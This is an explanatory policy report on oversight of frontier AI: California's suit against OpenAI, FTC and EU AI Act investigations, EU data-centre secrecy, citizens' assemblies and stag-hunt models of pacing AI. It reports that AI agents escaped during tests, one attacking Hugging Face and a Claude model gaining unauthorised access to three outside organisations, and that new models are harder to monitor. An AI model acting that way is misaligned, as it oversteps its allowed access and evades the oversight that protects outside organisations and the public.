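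OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His objection to the choice of defendant is fair, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own practices.

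Bonta also disputes that the company has been open. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages that described selected incidents only in general terms, and that it refused to detail all the incidents it knew of. Unlike a published report, a subpoena lets the investigator choose what information to request. Bonta had been promised "timely information" about OpenAI's operations in his memorandum a year earlier, but by his own account even subpoenas did not get him what he needed.

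On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. No court had ruled on either claim by early December.

Other states had already sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida was the first state to file such a suit, which also named Altman (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued in October, alleging that the chatbot hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice, among other harms. California's new case extends to OpenAI's internal work. It concerns experiments on unreleased models, which could harm people who have never used an OpenAI product.

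### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day in October that the eight states filed their suits. The agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The FTC's investigation had begun that summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and the European Commission was reportedly preparing its own.

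The FTC can investigate any AI provider that may have deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, whether or not it began as a charity. But its subpoenas only gather evidence, and the public may never see the answers unless the agency goes to court. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately. Holding both roles may help him understand the companies, but it also leaves the investigation close to a White House with its own plans for AI.

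### Conditions before harm, a lawsuit after it

In 2025 Bonta and Jennings could ask OpenAI for things that no statute required, such as regular meetings with its managers, without having to prove that it had harmed anyone. The company was running short of time and wanted to avoid their objection. However, they had to guess what might go wrong. They concentrated on who appoints directors and who can stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

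The charity's safety committee had a broader power to review how OpenAI develops models and to require changes. Bonta's lawsuit may establish what the committee knew about the tests and whether it used that power. The lawsuit meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because Bonta can demand documents and question executives under oath, and an independent judge will decide the case. The talks in 2025 were private, and residents of the two states could read the conditions only after the officials had agreed to them.

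The lawsuit's great weakness is how long it could take. The lead paint case took 19 years, and OpenAI may build several generations of models before a final judgment in this one. Money can compensate a company for a break-in, but some current and former OpenAI employees quoted in the complaint fear that a future loss of control could do irreversible damage, and a judgment would then come too late.

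Companies and states often settle such suits, so this case could also end in another set of negotiated conditions. Bonta would then have evidence of a particular failure to bargain with, and he could ask the judge to make the terms a court order. A company that disobeys a court order risks punishment for contempt, whereas enforcing the 2025 memorandum would first require a new case.

### An assembly on OpenAI's board

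Some reformers want the public to have power inside the company, so that oversight does not depend on an official noticing a problem. Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed a citizens' assembly of members from around the world that would join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Landemore and Rich Wilson, who works on democratic reform, repeat the idea in Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*. They argue that AI companies should not set their own limits, because the companies' interest in profit conflicts with humanity's welfare.

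The idea suits OpenAI better than most companies because the charity exists to benefit humanity, yet its directors choose their own successors. Unlike the participants in OpenAI's surveys, members of an assembly with seats on the board could also refuse a proposal.

It would be difficult to carry out literally. Delaware law requires a company's directors to be individual people, so an assembly could not itself be a director, though the charity could let it elect some. Directors also read confidential material and sometimes have to act within days, while assemblies usually meet over several weekends after months of preparation. Better democratic credentials might not have saved the board in 2023 either, because the staff were ready to leave and work elsewhere.

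An assembly would work better with a veto over a few major decisions. California's memorandum lists suitable ones: a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for the charity's shares and a move out of the state. Its 21-day notice period includes three weekends, as many as the Snohomish County assembly needed, but organisers would have to recruit the members in advance. The charity's board would also have to agree to share its power. Bonta and Jennings could have asked for that in 2025, when OpenAI needed their cooperation, but neither announced such a condition.

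### Who would vote the public's shares

*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, a non-profit that promotes economic democracy, proposes that the public own a governing share of every AI company above a certain size. It argues that rules only limit a company from outside, while ownership can change the company's goals. It cites American broadcasting, where stations had to serve the public in return for their licences until industry lobbying wore those obligations away. Lobbying could weaken public ownership too, since companies can lobby whoever votes the public's shares.

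One Project wants democratic institutions, independent of any administration, to hold the shares. It suggests several legal forms, including community trusts, public investment funds and "golden shares", which give their holder special rights such as a veto. It does not settle how such an institution would instruct its representatives on an ordinary board decision, such as whether to spend another $10 billion on chips.

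How much control a government gains from a stake in a company depends on the terms, as two recent US examples show. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, but it has almost no control because it accepted no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. In the steelmaker US Steel it holds a single golden share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the president block the closure of certain plants or a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh. The executive branch holds the rights in both companies, so the public can influence how those rights are used only by electing a different president.

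The terms attached to shares also matter at OpenAI. The foundation's 26 per cent would be a minority stake if every share had an equal vote, but the Class N shares let it appoint every director. One Project also cites Germany, where workers hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies. But the chair has a second vote to break a tie, and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree on who it should be.

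One Project thinks the most likely route to public ownership is a crisis in which AI companies need a rescue and the government demands shares in return. Something similar happened when General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. The US Treasury ended up with about 61 per cent of the company, but chose to stay out of most business decisions and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. A government that rescues a company in an emergency usually wants its money back quickly, so it is unlikely to protect the public's interest in AI over the long term. Legislators who want a different outcome would have to write the terms before the crisis.

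### Whether a state with shares would regulate less

There is some evidence that governments regulate what they own less strictly. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared how publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States complied with clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised. Most of the public facilities were local services wholly owned by a government, so the effect might be weaker for a minority stake in an AI company, although much more money would be at stake, which could strengthen it.

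Any shareholder with the power to restrain an AI company can lose money by using it. In a hypothetical case, a government owns 10 per cent of a provider worth $500 billion, and its regulator is considering whether to delay a dangerous model. If the delay would lower the share price by 4 per cent, the government's stake would lose $2 billion in value, and the budget minister would know this before the regulator decided. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same problem, because its safety committee can halt a release, and doing so could reduce the wealth from which the foundation makes its grants.

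States have a financial interest in these companies even without owning shares, because they collect taxes from them. California's memorandum mentions thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and future tax revenue. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among his achievements. The state's interest did not stop him from suing the company a year later, but an elected prosecutor can gain votes from a lawsuit that a finance ministry would rather avoid. A government that buys shares could reduce the conflict of interest by giving them to a separate fund and ensuring that its regulators neither influence nor benefit from the returns.

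Public ownership of the computers would avoid some of these conflicts, because the state would not need shares in the companies it regulates. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, includes a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and for AI that benefits the public. A consortium of 14 members from universities, labour organisations, public interest groups and technical fields would design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027. State officials and legislative leaders appoint the members, and none are elected by the public or chosen by lottery. The cluster would preferably be housed within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. These provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them, and the law itself provides none. A cluster that researchers could afford to use would let people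 outside the companies test AI models and build their own, but it would give the public no control over frontier models in private data centres. It would also need land, power and water, so the state would have to answer to the cluster's neighbours as other data centre operators do.

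## The European Union's powers over AI models and its secrecy about data centres

California had to go to court to seek orders about how OpenAI tests its models. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), can demand information about a model, examine it and restrict its sale in Europe without going to court first. The Commission also collects figures on individual data centres' electricity and water use, but it keeps those figures from the people who live nearby.

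The EU's powers over AI models come from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for model providers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include the frontier models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

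### From a question to a fine

In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers measures and *Article 101* covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out most of these tasks.

1. **Request for information.** After an optional informal dialogue, the Commission can demand the provider's documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for a false or incomplete answer.
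2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The testers' access can include the source code, the files that make up the trained model, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did.
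3. **Measures.** The Commission can ask the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
4. **Proceedings.** Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
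5. **Decision.** The Commission can fine a provider that, deliberately or through negligence, broke the Act, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer without testing a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

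The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover favours providers that grow quickly. If a firm's turnover doubled from €20 billion to €40 billion in the year of the decision, a fine of €600 million would be 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover but only 1.5 per cent of the current year's.

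Losing the European market could cost a large provider more than the fine. But withdrawing the model would also hurt European businesses that had built products on it, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

### Who can start a case, and who can follow it

The Commission can act on its own initiative. A scientific panel of independent experts, most of them academics, can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk (*Article 90* of the Act). A simple majority of the panel must support the alert. The AI Office must process it within two weeks but may close it without acting, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

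Companies that build products on another firm's model have the right to complain to the AI Office. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before it closes the case. People who only use a model, or are harmed by it, have no equivalent right against its provider, although they can complain to a national authority.

The public can follow very little of this. The Commission did not name the AI companies to which it sent its first requests in the summer, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Members of the scientific panel sign a declaration of confidentiality. A provider that receives preliminary findings can ask to see the Commission's file, but the procedure gives outsiders no such access.

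Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish a fine or the reasons for it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does require this, so EU lawmakers evidently had no general objection to publication. The Commission would almost certainly announce a large fine anyway. The lack of a requirement matters more when the Commission closes a case without a fine, because the public might never learn what it found.

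Voters can influence the Commission through the European Parliament, which they elect. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can question commissioners and set up committees of inquiry. They can also dismiss the whole Commission if two thirds of the votes cast, representing a majority of all MEPs, are in favour. A motion to do so failed in July 2025 by 360 votes to 175. Parliament cannot order the Commission to investigate a company, and dismissing every commissioner would be an extreme response to a disagreement over one AI model.

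MEPs therefore rely mostly on public criticism. Axel Voss, a German MEP and ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Two other MEPs joined an open letter pointing out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

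The AI Office currently has little capacity to oversee AI companies. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to oversee companies with far more engineers, though the Commission can hire outside experts to help with an evaluation.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test of these powers concerns the attack on Hugging Face that led California to sue OpenAI, and a similar incident at Anthropic in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

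Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies, and the public learned their names from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

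In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had therefore not accused either company of breaking the law.

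### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The companies may not have to defend their conduct if they can show that the Act does not apply to it. As quoted by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Legislators included this exclusion to protect scientific freedom and innovation. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on them.

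The exemption covers only the period before release, so whether it applies depends largely on which models were involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as one of the two models that broke out, whereas California's lawsuit concerns models that OpenAI had not released. If a model was already on the European market, OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on the exemption.

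The Commission could argue that the duty to assess risks begins before a model is released. In its 2025 guidelines, it took the view that a model's life cycle starts with its main training run. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, guidelines cannot override a law, and the exemption explicitly mentions testing.

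The Act could also cover an unreleased frontier model if its provider had put it to work internally, for example writing the company's code. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a provider builds into its own AI system sometimes does not count as placed on the market if its use is purely internal, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exception. The argument for covering the model is weaker if the provider was only testing it.

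The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An agent that escapes onto another company's servers does not fit this description well. Still, it would be odd if the Act regulated a company that asked permission to test its agents in public but not one whose agents got out by accident.

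The wording favours the companies if they were only testing unreleased models. The Commission would then have strong powers over the models that Europeans can buy but weak powers over the experiments that have so far done the damage. The Court of Justice would make the final ruling, but only if the Commission issued a decision and the company appealed.

### What data centres must report

The AI Act does not regulate where operators build data centres or how much water they use. The EU collects that information through its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, which requires operators to report each year on any data centre with at least 0.5 MW of computing equipment. This threshold covers sites far smaller than the 25 MW that several Ohio towns still allow.

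The Commission set out the details in a delegated regulation in 2024, using powers the directive gave it. Operators report, among other things, their electricity use, water use, reuse of waste heat and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. If a site uses 120 units and its computers receive 100 of them, its PUE is 1.2. The other 20 units go mainly to cooling and electrical losses.

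The Commission and national authorities can see the figures for each site, while the public gets only national and EU-wide totals and averages. If 40 data centres in one country together used 4 million cubic metres of water a year, a resident could work out that the average was 100,000 cubic metres. But she could not tell whether the data centre next door used 5,000 or a million, and the effect on her local river or aquifer depends on that figure.

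Even the totals are incomplete, because only 36 per cent of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported by spring 2026, according to Schmidt and Joyner (2026) in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. The Commission considered only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable. Ireland, where a campaigner says data centres use 23 per cent of the electricity, missed the first two rounds of reporting, according to The Journal.

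### How the figures became confidential

The directive requires operators to publish their own figures, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. It also requires the Commission to set up a public database with aggregate figures. The Commission's December 2023 draft of the detailed rules provided for publication "in aggregated form".

Schmidt and Joyner discovered that in early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article for the Commission's draft regulation. It classed all information on individual data centres as commercially confidential, so that nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. The final regulation, published in March 2024, contained the article almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* prints Microsoft's wording beside the Commission's.

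The Commission denies that it copied the text verbatim, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). It told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. It also held three consultation workshops, averaging more than 150 participants each, and received more than a hundred written contributions, according to an official account quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*.

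The Commission is right that it never planned to publish every site's figures in its database, but the added article also affects requests for information. Without it, an official asked for one site's water use would have had to consider whether that figure was a trade secret. The article instead treats every figure for every site as confidential in advance. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they were "obliged" to keep the information confidential. The article applies across the whole EU, whereas American developers obtain secrecy through non-disclosure agreements with one mayor at a time.

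Under EU law, Parliament could have vetoed the delegated regulation within a fixed period, but it let the regulation pass. After the investigation appeared in April 2026, a group of MEPs wrote to the Commission to demand that it drop the article, which they called "unlawful", according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. They may well be right, but Parliament's best chance to act was two years earlier.

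### The right to environmental information

The legal objection rests mainly on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that binds the EU and all its member states. Under the convention, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority may refuse in order to protect legitimate commercial interests, but it must interpret this exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. It cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

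It is debatable how much of a data centre's report concerns emissions. Data on exhaust from diesel generators clearly does, but data on water consumption probably doesn't, and most of the emissions caused by a site's electricity use come from power stations elsewhere. The authority may still refuse to release the water and electricity figures, but only after weighing the interests in the particular case.

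A blanket rule is hard to reconcile with that duty. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article could breach EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention and could not recall a comparable case. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, has filed a legal challenge under the convention over the EU's secrecy about data centres' environmental impact, according to *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026). It had filed by early November, and there was no sign of a ruling a month later. The challenge's strongest ground is probably the scholars' argument that a general presumption of confidentiality cannot replace a decision on each request. Judging by its public statements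 and its answers to earlier requests, the Commission will probably argue that the figures are commercially sensitive and that it followed its normal procedure in adopting the rule.

Such cases can be slow. In 2025 the legal group ClientEarth asked the Commission to repeal separate rules that restrict access to its internal documents, and went to court when the Commission refused. A victory for Lighthouse Reports might not open the database, because the Commission could then consider each request separately and still refuse many.

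### Trade secrets and security

The trade-secret argument has some force. A site's electricity use gives rivals an idea of how much computing it does, and a low PUE may point to a better cooling system. If a data centre serves only one customer, its figures also reveal something about that customer's business.

But annual totals reveal much less than designs or contracts. Google publishes the PUE of individual campuses, and Meta publishes electricity and water figures for individual data centres. Both belong to the lobby group that asked for secrecy, so at least some of its members can evidently disclose such figures and stay in business. The EU also publishes pollution figures for individual steelworks and chemical plants, which have competitors too.

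After the Commission raised the problem of commercial confidentiality, Charis Papaevangelou asked it for figures for each site with the names removed. This would avoid most of that problem, although a competitor might still guess which site was which in a country with only a few large data centres. The Commission could withhold the figures for the few sites that were easy to identify, and researchers could still compare the others.

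Operators also keep details secret for security reasons. They have good reason to hide floor plans, cable routes and the layout of backup power, which could help someone plan an attack. A year's total water consumption would be of little use to an attacker, and anyone can find a large data centre on a satellite image. The EU's article bases confidentiality on the commercial interests of owners and operators and does not mention security.

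People close to the Commission say it also fears that operators might stop reporting if it published their figures. This is a poor argument for secrecy, because nearly two thirds of eligible sites failed to report even though they were guaranteed confidentiality. Reporting is a legal duty, and member states can penalise operators that ignore it.

The Commission plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres. These will let residents compare sites on a few indicators, though most of what operators report will stay confidential. The Commission is also revising the delegated regulation, so it could narrow the article without waiting for a court ruling.

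### What Europeans want

People vs Big Tech, a coalition of more than 170 civil society organisations, commissioned a YouGov poll in six EU countries and the United Kingdom and published it on 1 December 2026. YouGov questioned more than 1,000 adults in each EU country and 2,366 in the UK. Palstra (2026), in *Homes first, data centres last*, reports these results, with the range from the lowest country to the highest:

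| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Local communities should get a vote on whether a data centre is built | 74–87% |
| Decision-makers should enforce strict environmental limits | 69–91% |
| AI and technology companies should pay the extra household energy costs a data centre may create | 54–86% |
| Data centres should come last for grid connections, after homes and local industry | 74–88% |

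The last result is unsurprising because few people would put a data centre ahead of their own home. Support for local votes is better evidence because it was high in all seven countries, but respondents, unlike the voters of Clarksville, did not have to weigh a vote against lost jobs or tax revenue. The coalition campaigns against large technology companies and chose the questions, so another sponsor might have asked about those losses.

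People were more divided over expansion itself. Majorities opposed plans to triple data centres in Ireland (68 per cent), the UK (64 per cent) and France (55 per cent). Opponents also outnumbered supporters in Italy, Poland and Spain, but Germans were evenly split. Palstra says the question was about the number of data centres, whereas the EU's target is to triple capacity, which could be done with far fewer new buildings if each were larger.

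YouGov began its interviews a few days after protests against data centres on the weekend of 7 November. More than 100 groups in 15 countries had joined the campaign, including Global Action Plan in the UK, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Spain's Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud dries up my river"). They want a moratorium on new large data centres. Owen Espley of Global Action Plan told Jahangir that a moratorium would allow time for democratic debate about the effects of data centres on energy, water and society.

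Campaigners in west London complain, among other things, about the lack of information on individual sites. Olivia Law-Zygadlo, who lives near a cluster of eight working data centres in Park Royal, has been piecing together figures on them herself, according to The Urban Activist's *Why There Is Community Opposition to Data Centres* (2026). During a summer heatwave, an elderly neighbour measured 39°C inside her home. Nobody has shown that the data centres contributed, and residents cannot investigate properly without knowing how much heat each one gives off. The Commission's article does not apply in the UK, which has left the EU, but residents there lack the same information.

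EU policy is moving towards building data centres faster. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to at least triple Europe's capacity within five to seven years. Supporters want Europe to depend less on foreign computing firms, and an AI industry needs somewhere to run its models. However, American companies are among the largest investors. Amazon alone is investing €33 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure in Spain.

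Another Commission proposal, from December 2025, would speed up environmental assessments of major projects, including many of the largest data centres. Microsoft had lobbied for deadlines on permits. In most places, local votes of the kind the poll describes would require changes to national or local planning law. Residents can already take part in public consultations, but the bill would shorten these to at most 90 days. They would have that long to assess a new data centre's likely demand for water, without access to the figures its operator has reported for similar sites.

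## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on frontier AI

No public body has authority over frontier AI everywhere. The European Commission, for example, can keep a frontier model off the European market but cannot stop a company from training it in Texas or Beijing. Some theorists and campaigners want to fill part of that gap with a global citizens' assembly, whose members would be chosen by lottery from every region.

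Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early proposal for a global assembly, alongside local ones, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister at the time. The three cited as a precedent the Conference on the Future of Europe, for which the EU chose 800 citizens by lottery in 2021 and had them deliberate in 24 languages.

A year later Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, used interviews and workshops to work out what such an assembly could look like. The resulting options paper has five designs, which The Living Library and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarise:

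1. **Review.** Citizens deliberate on AI summits and scientific reports.
2. **Independent global assembly.** Its members write consensus reports and try to shift the public debate as well as policy.
3. **Distributed dialogue.** Partners hold local discussions on a common plan, a global report combines the results, and each partner then presses for change at home.
4. **Collective intelligence.** Large numbers of people take part through digital platforms, and the results go to industry and policymakers.
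5. **Commissioning body.** A group of experts pays existing assemblies to take up AI, for example by asking a standing climate assembly to consider its environmental effects.

The designs differ most in whose cooperation they need. The first depends on summit organisers being willing to listen, while the third can start anywhere a local partner can provide a room. The fifth would suit South Korea, whose climate assembly already had AI and data centres among its candidate topics. Participants in all five designs advise or persuade but do not make the decisions.

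### Landemore's three tiers

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned that AI might become radically more powerful within a decade and called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. A month later, Landemore pointed out that the public was missing from that list. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, but doubts there is time. Her plan therefore begins with a fast consultation and adds slower stages.

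| Tier | Who takes part | What they produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation through chatbots | Potentially hundreds of millions of users, each talking to an AI model | An interim draft of what people want AI to do and never do | Months |
| Online deliberation | People who talk to each other in real time, with AI facilitators | A richer text that corrects the draft | Longer |
| Citizens' assemblies | Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, and then a global assembly | A text that ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier ones | Years |

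The first tier would use chatbots as interviewers. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Gemini and Meta AI have similar numbers, so the three companies that run them could ask a large part of humanity the same questions within a week. AI models would then condense the answers into a draft constitution for AI. Landemore wants the draft to show where regions disagree. For example, people in the West may put more weight on privacy, and people in Africa and India on development.

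The companies would run this tier because nobody else can reach so many people. Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, by name, to build on their earlier consultations. The United Nations would convene the concluding assembly and keep the companies from owning the process.

The finished text would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who flouted it would damage their reputation. Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to miss out on joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. The countries and companies that control the research and the chips, not the assembly, would have to impose those losses, so the plan needs a coalition before it has much force.

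Landemore concedes that people who answer a chatbot may not represent humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. However, the United States, which ratified its constitution in 1788, did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. The third tier, a global assembly, is a better answer because it could replace whatever the chatbots had drafted.

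### Pacing frontier AI as a stag hunt

In September, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a narrower role for a global assembly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

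AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Tang would slow only some AI systems. In an interview with a Japanese television programme, recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation tools, which people know to be safe, should keep accelerating, while the compute meant for the least understood systems should go to safer uses.

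Landemore and Tang argue that competition keeps companies racing even when they agree on the need to slow down. American companies compete with one another within a larger race between the United States and China. Each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American companies and officials then cite China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he doubts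 the others. In the case of AI, the stag is a pace slow enough for developers to make their models safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

To make the argument precise, suppose companies A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives invented payoffs for A, and B's are symmetric.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
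| A races | 3 | 3 |

If B restrains, A does best to restrain as well. If B races, A does best to race. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and the companies can get stuck in the second although both prefer the first. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will restrain. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 3 for certain, so restraint pays when:

4*p* > 3, or *p* > 3/4

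A company that is 70 per cent sure of its rival will race, even though it would rather not.

Verification can raise A's confidence if evaluators inside B report that B is keeping to the agreed pace. They might also detect cheating early enough for A to catch up, which would make misplaced trust less harmful. If that raised A's payoff from 0 to 2 when only A shows restraint, restraint would be A's better choice when 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3, so A would need to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure that B would also show restraint.

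Trust is harder when more companies are involved. Suppose a company has four rivals, each rival independently restrains itself with probability *q*, and a single defector ruins the slowdown. The company then needs *q*⁴ > 3/4, which means being more than about 93 per cent confident that each rival will restrain itself.

### When a lone lead is worth more than joint restraint

The argument depends heavily on how much a company values racing while its rival holds back. If A values that lead at 5 instead of 3, A gets 5 by racing when B holds back and 3 when B races, compared with 4 and 0 by holding back. A now races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons in the same way, so each gets 3 although both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance is no longer enough, because even a company certain of its rival's restraint gains 1 by racing.

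Somebody would then have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on racing would lower the payoff from racing alone to 3 and from racing together to 1, which would turn the game back into a stag hunt. Verification would still be needed to detect racing, but someone would also have to enforce the penalty. Rivals could also punish a cheat by racing too, unless the cheat's lead was already too large to close.

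The game each player faces depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose a lone lead is worth 6 if the leader keeps control of its models and nothing if it loses control. If the probability of losing control is *d*, the lead is worth 6(1 − *d*) on average. This is more than the 4 from joint restraint whenever *d* is below one third. A government that worries less about losing control may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma while its rival faces a stag hunt.

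Donald Trump's public position fits the prisoner's dilemma better. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), he has also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

Trump's government can also punish restraint, which could remove the incentive for American companies to cooperate in a stag hunt. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump threatened frontier companies with "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. If the threat lowered each company's payoff from joint restraint by 2, that payoff would be only 2, less than the 3 from racing, and the companies would have reason to race even if they fully trusted each other.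 In late September the companies' leaders signed a voluntary White House accord that allows them to meet and agree on safety standards. Austin thinks the administration could still use competition law against coordination it dislikes, including a slowdown.

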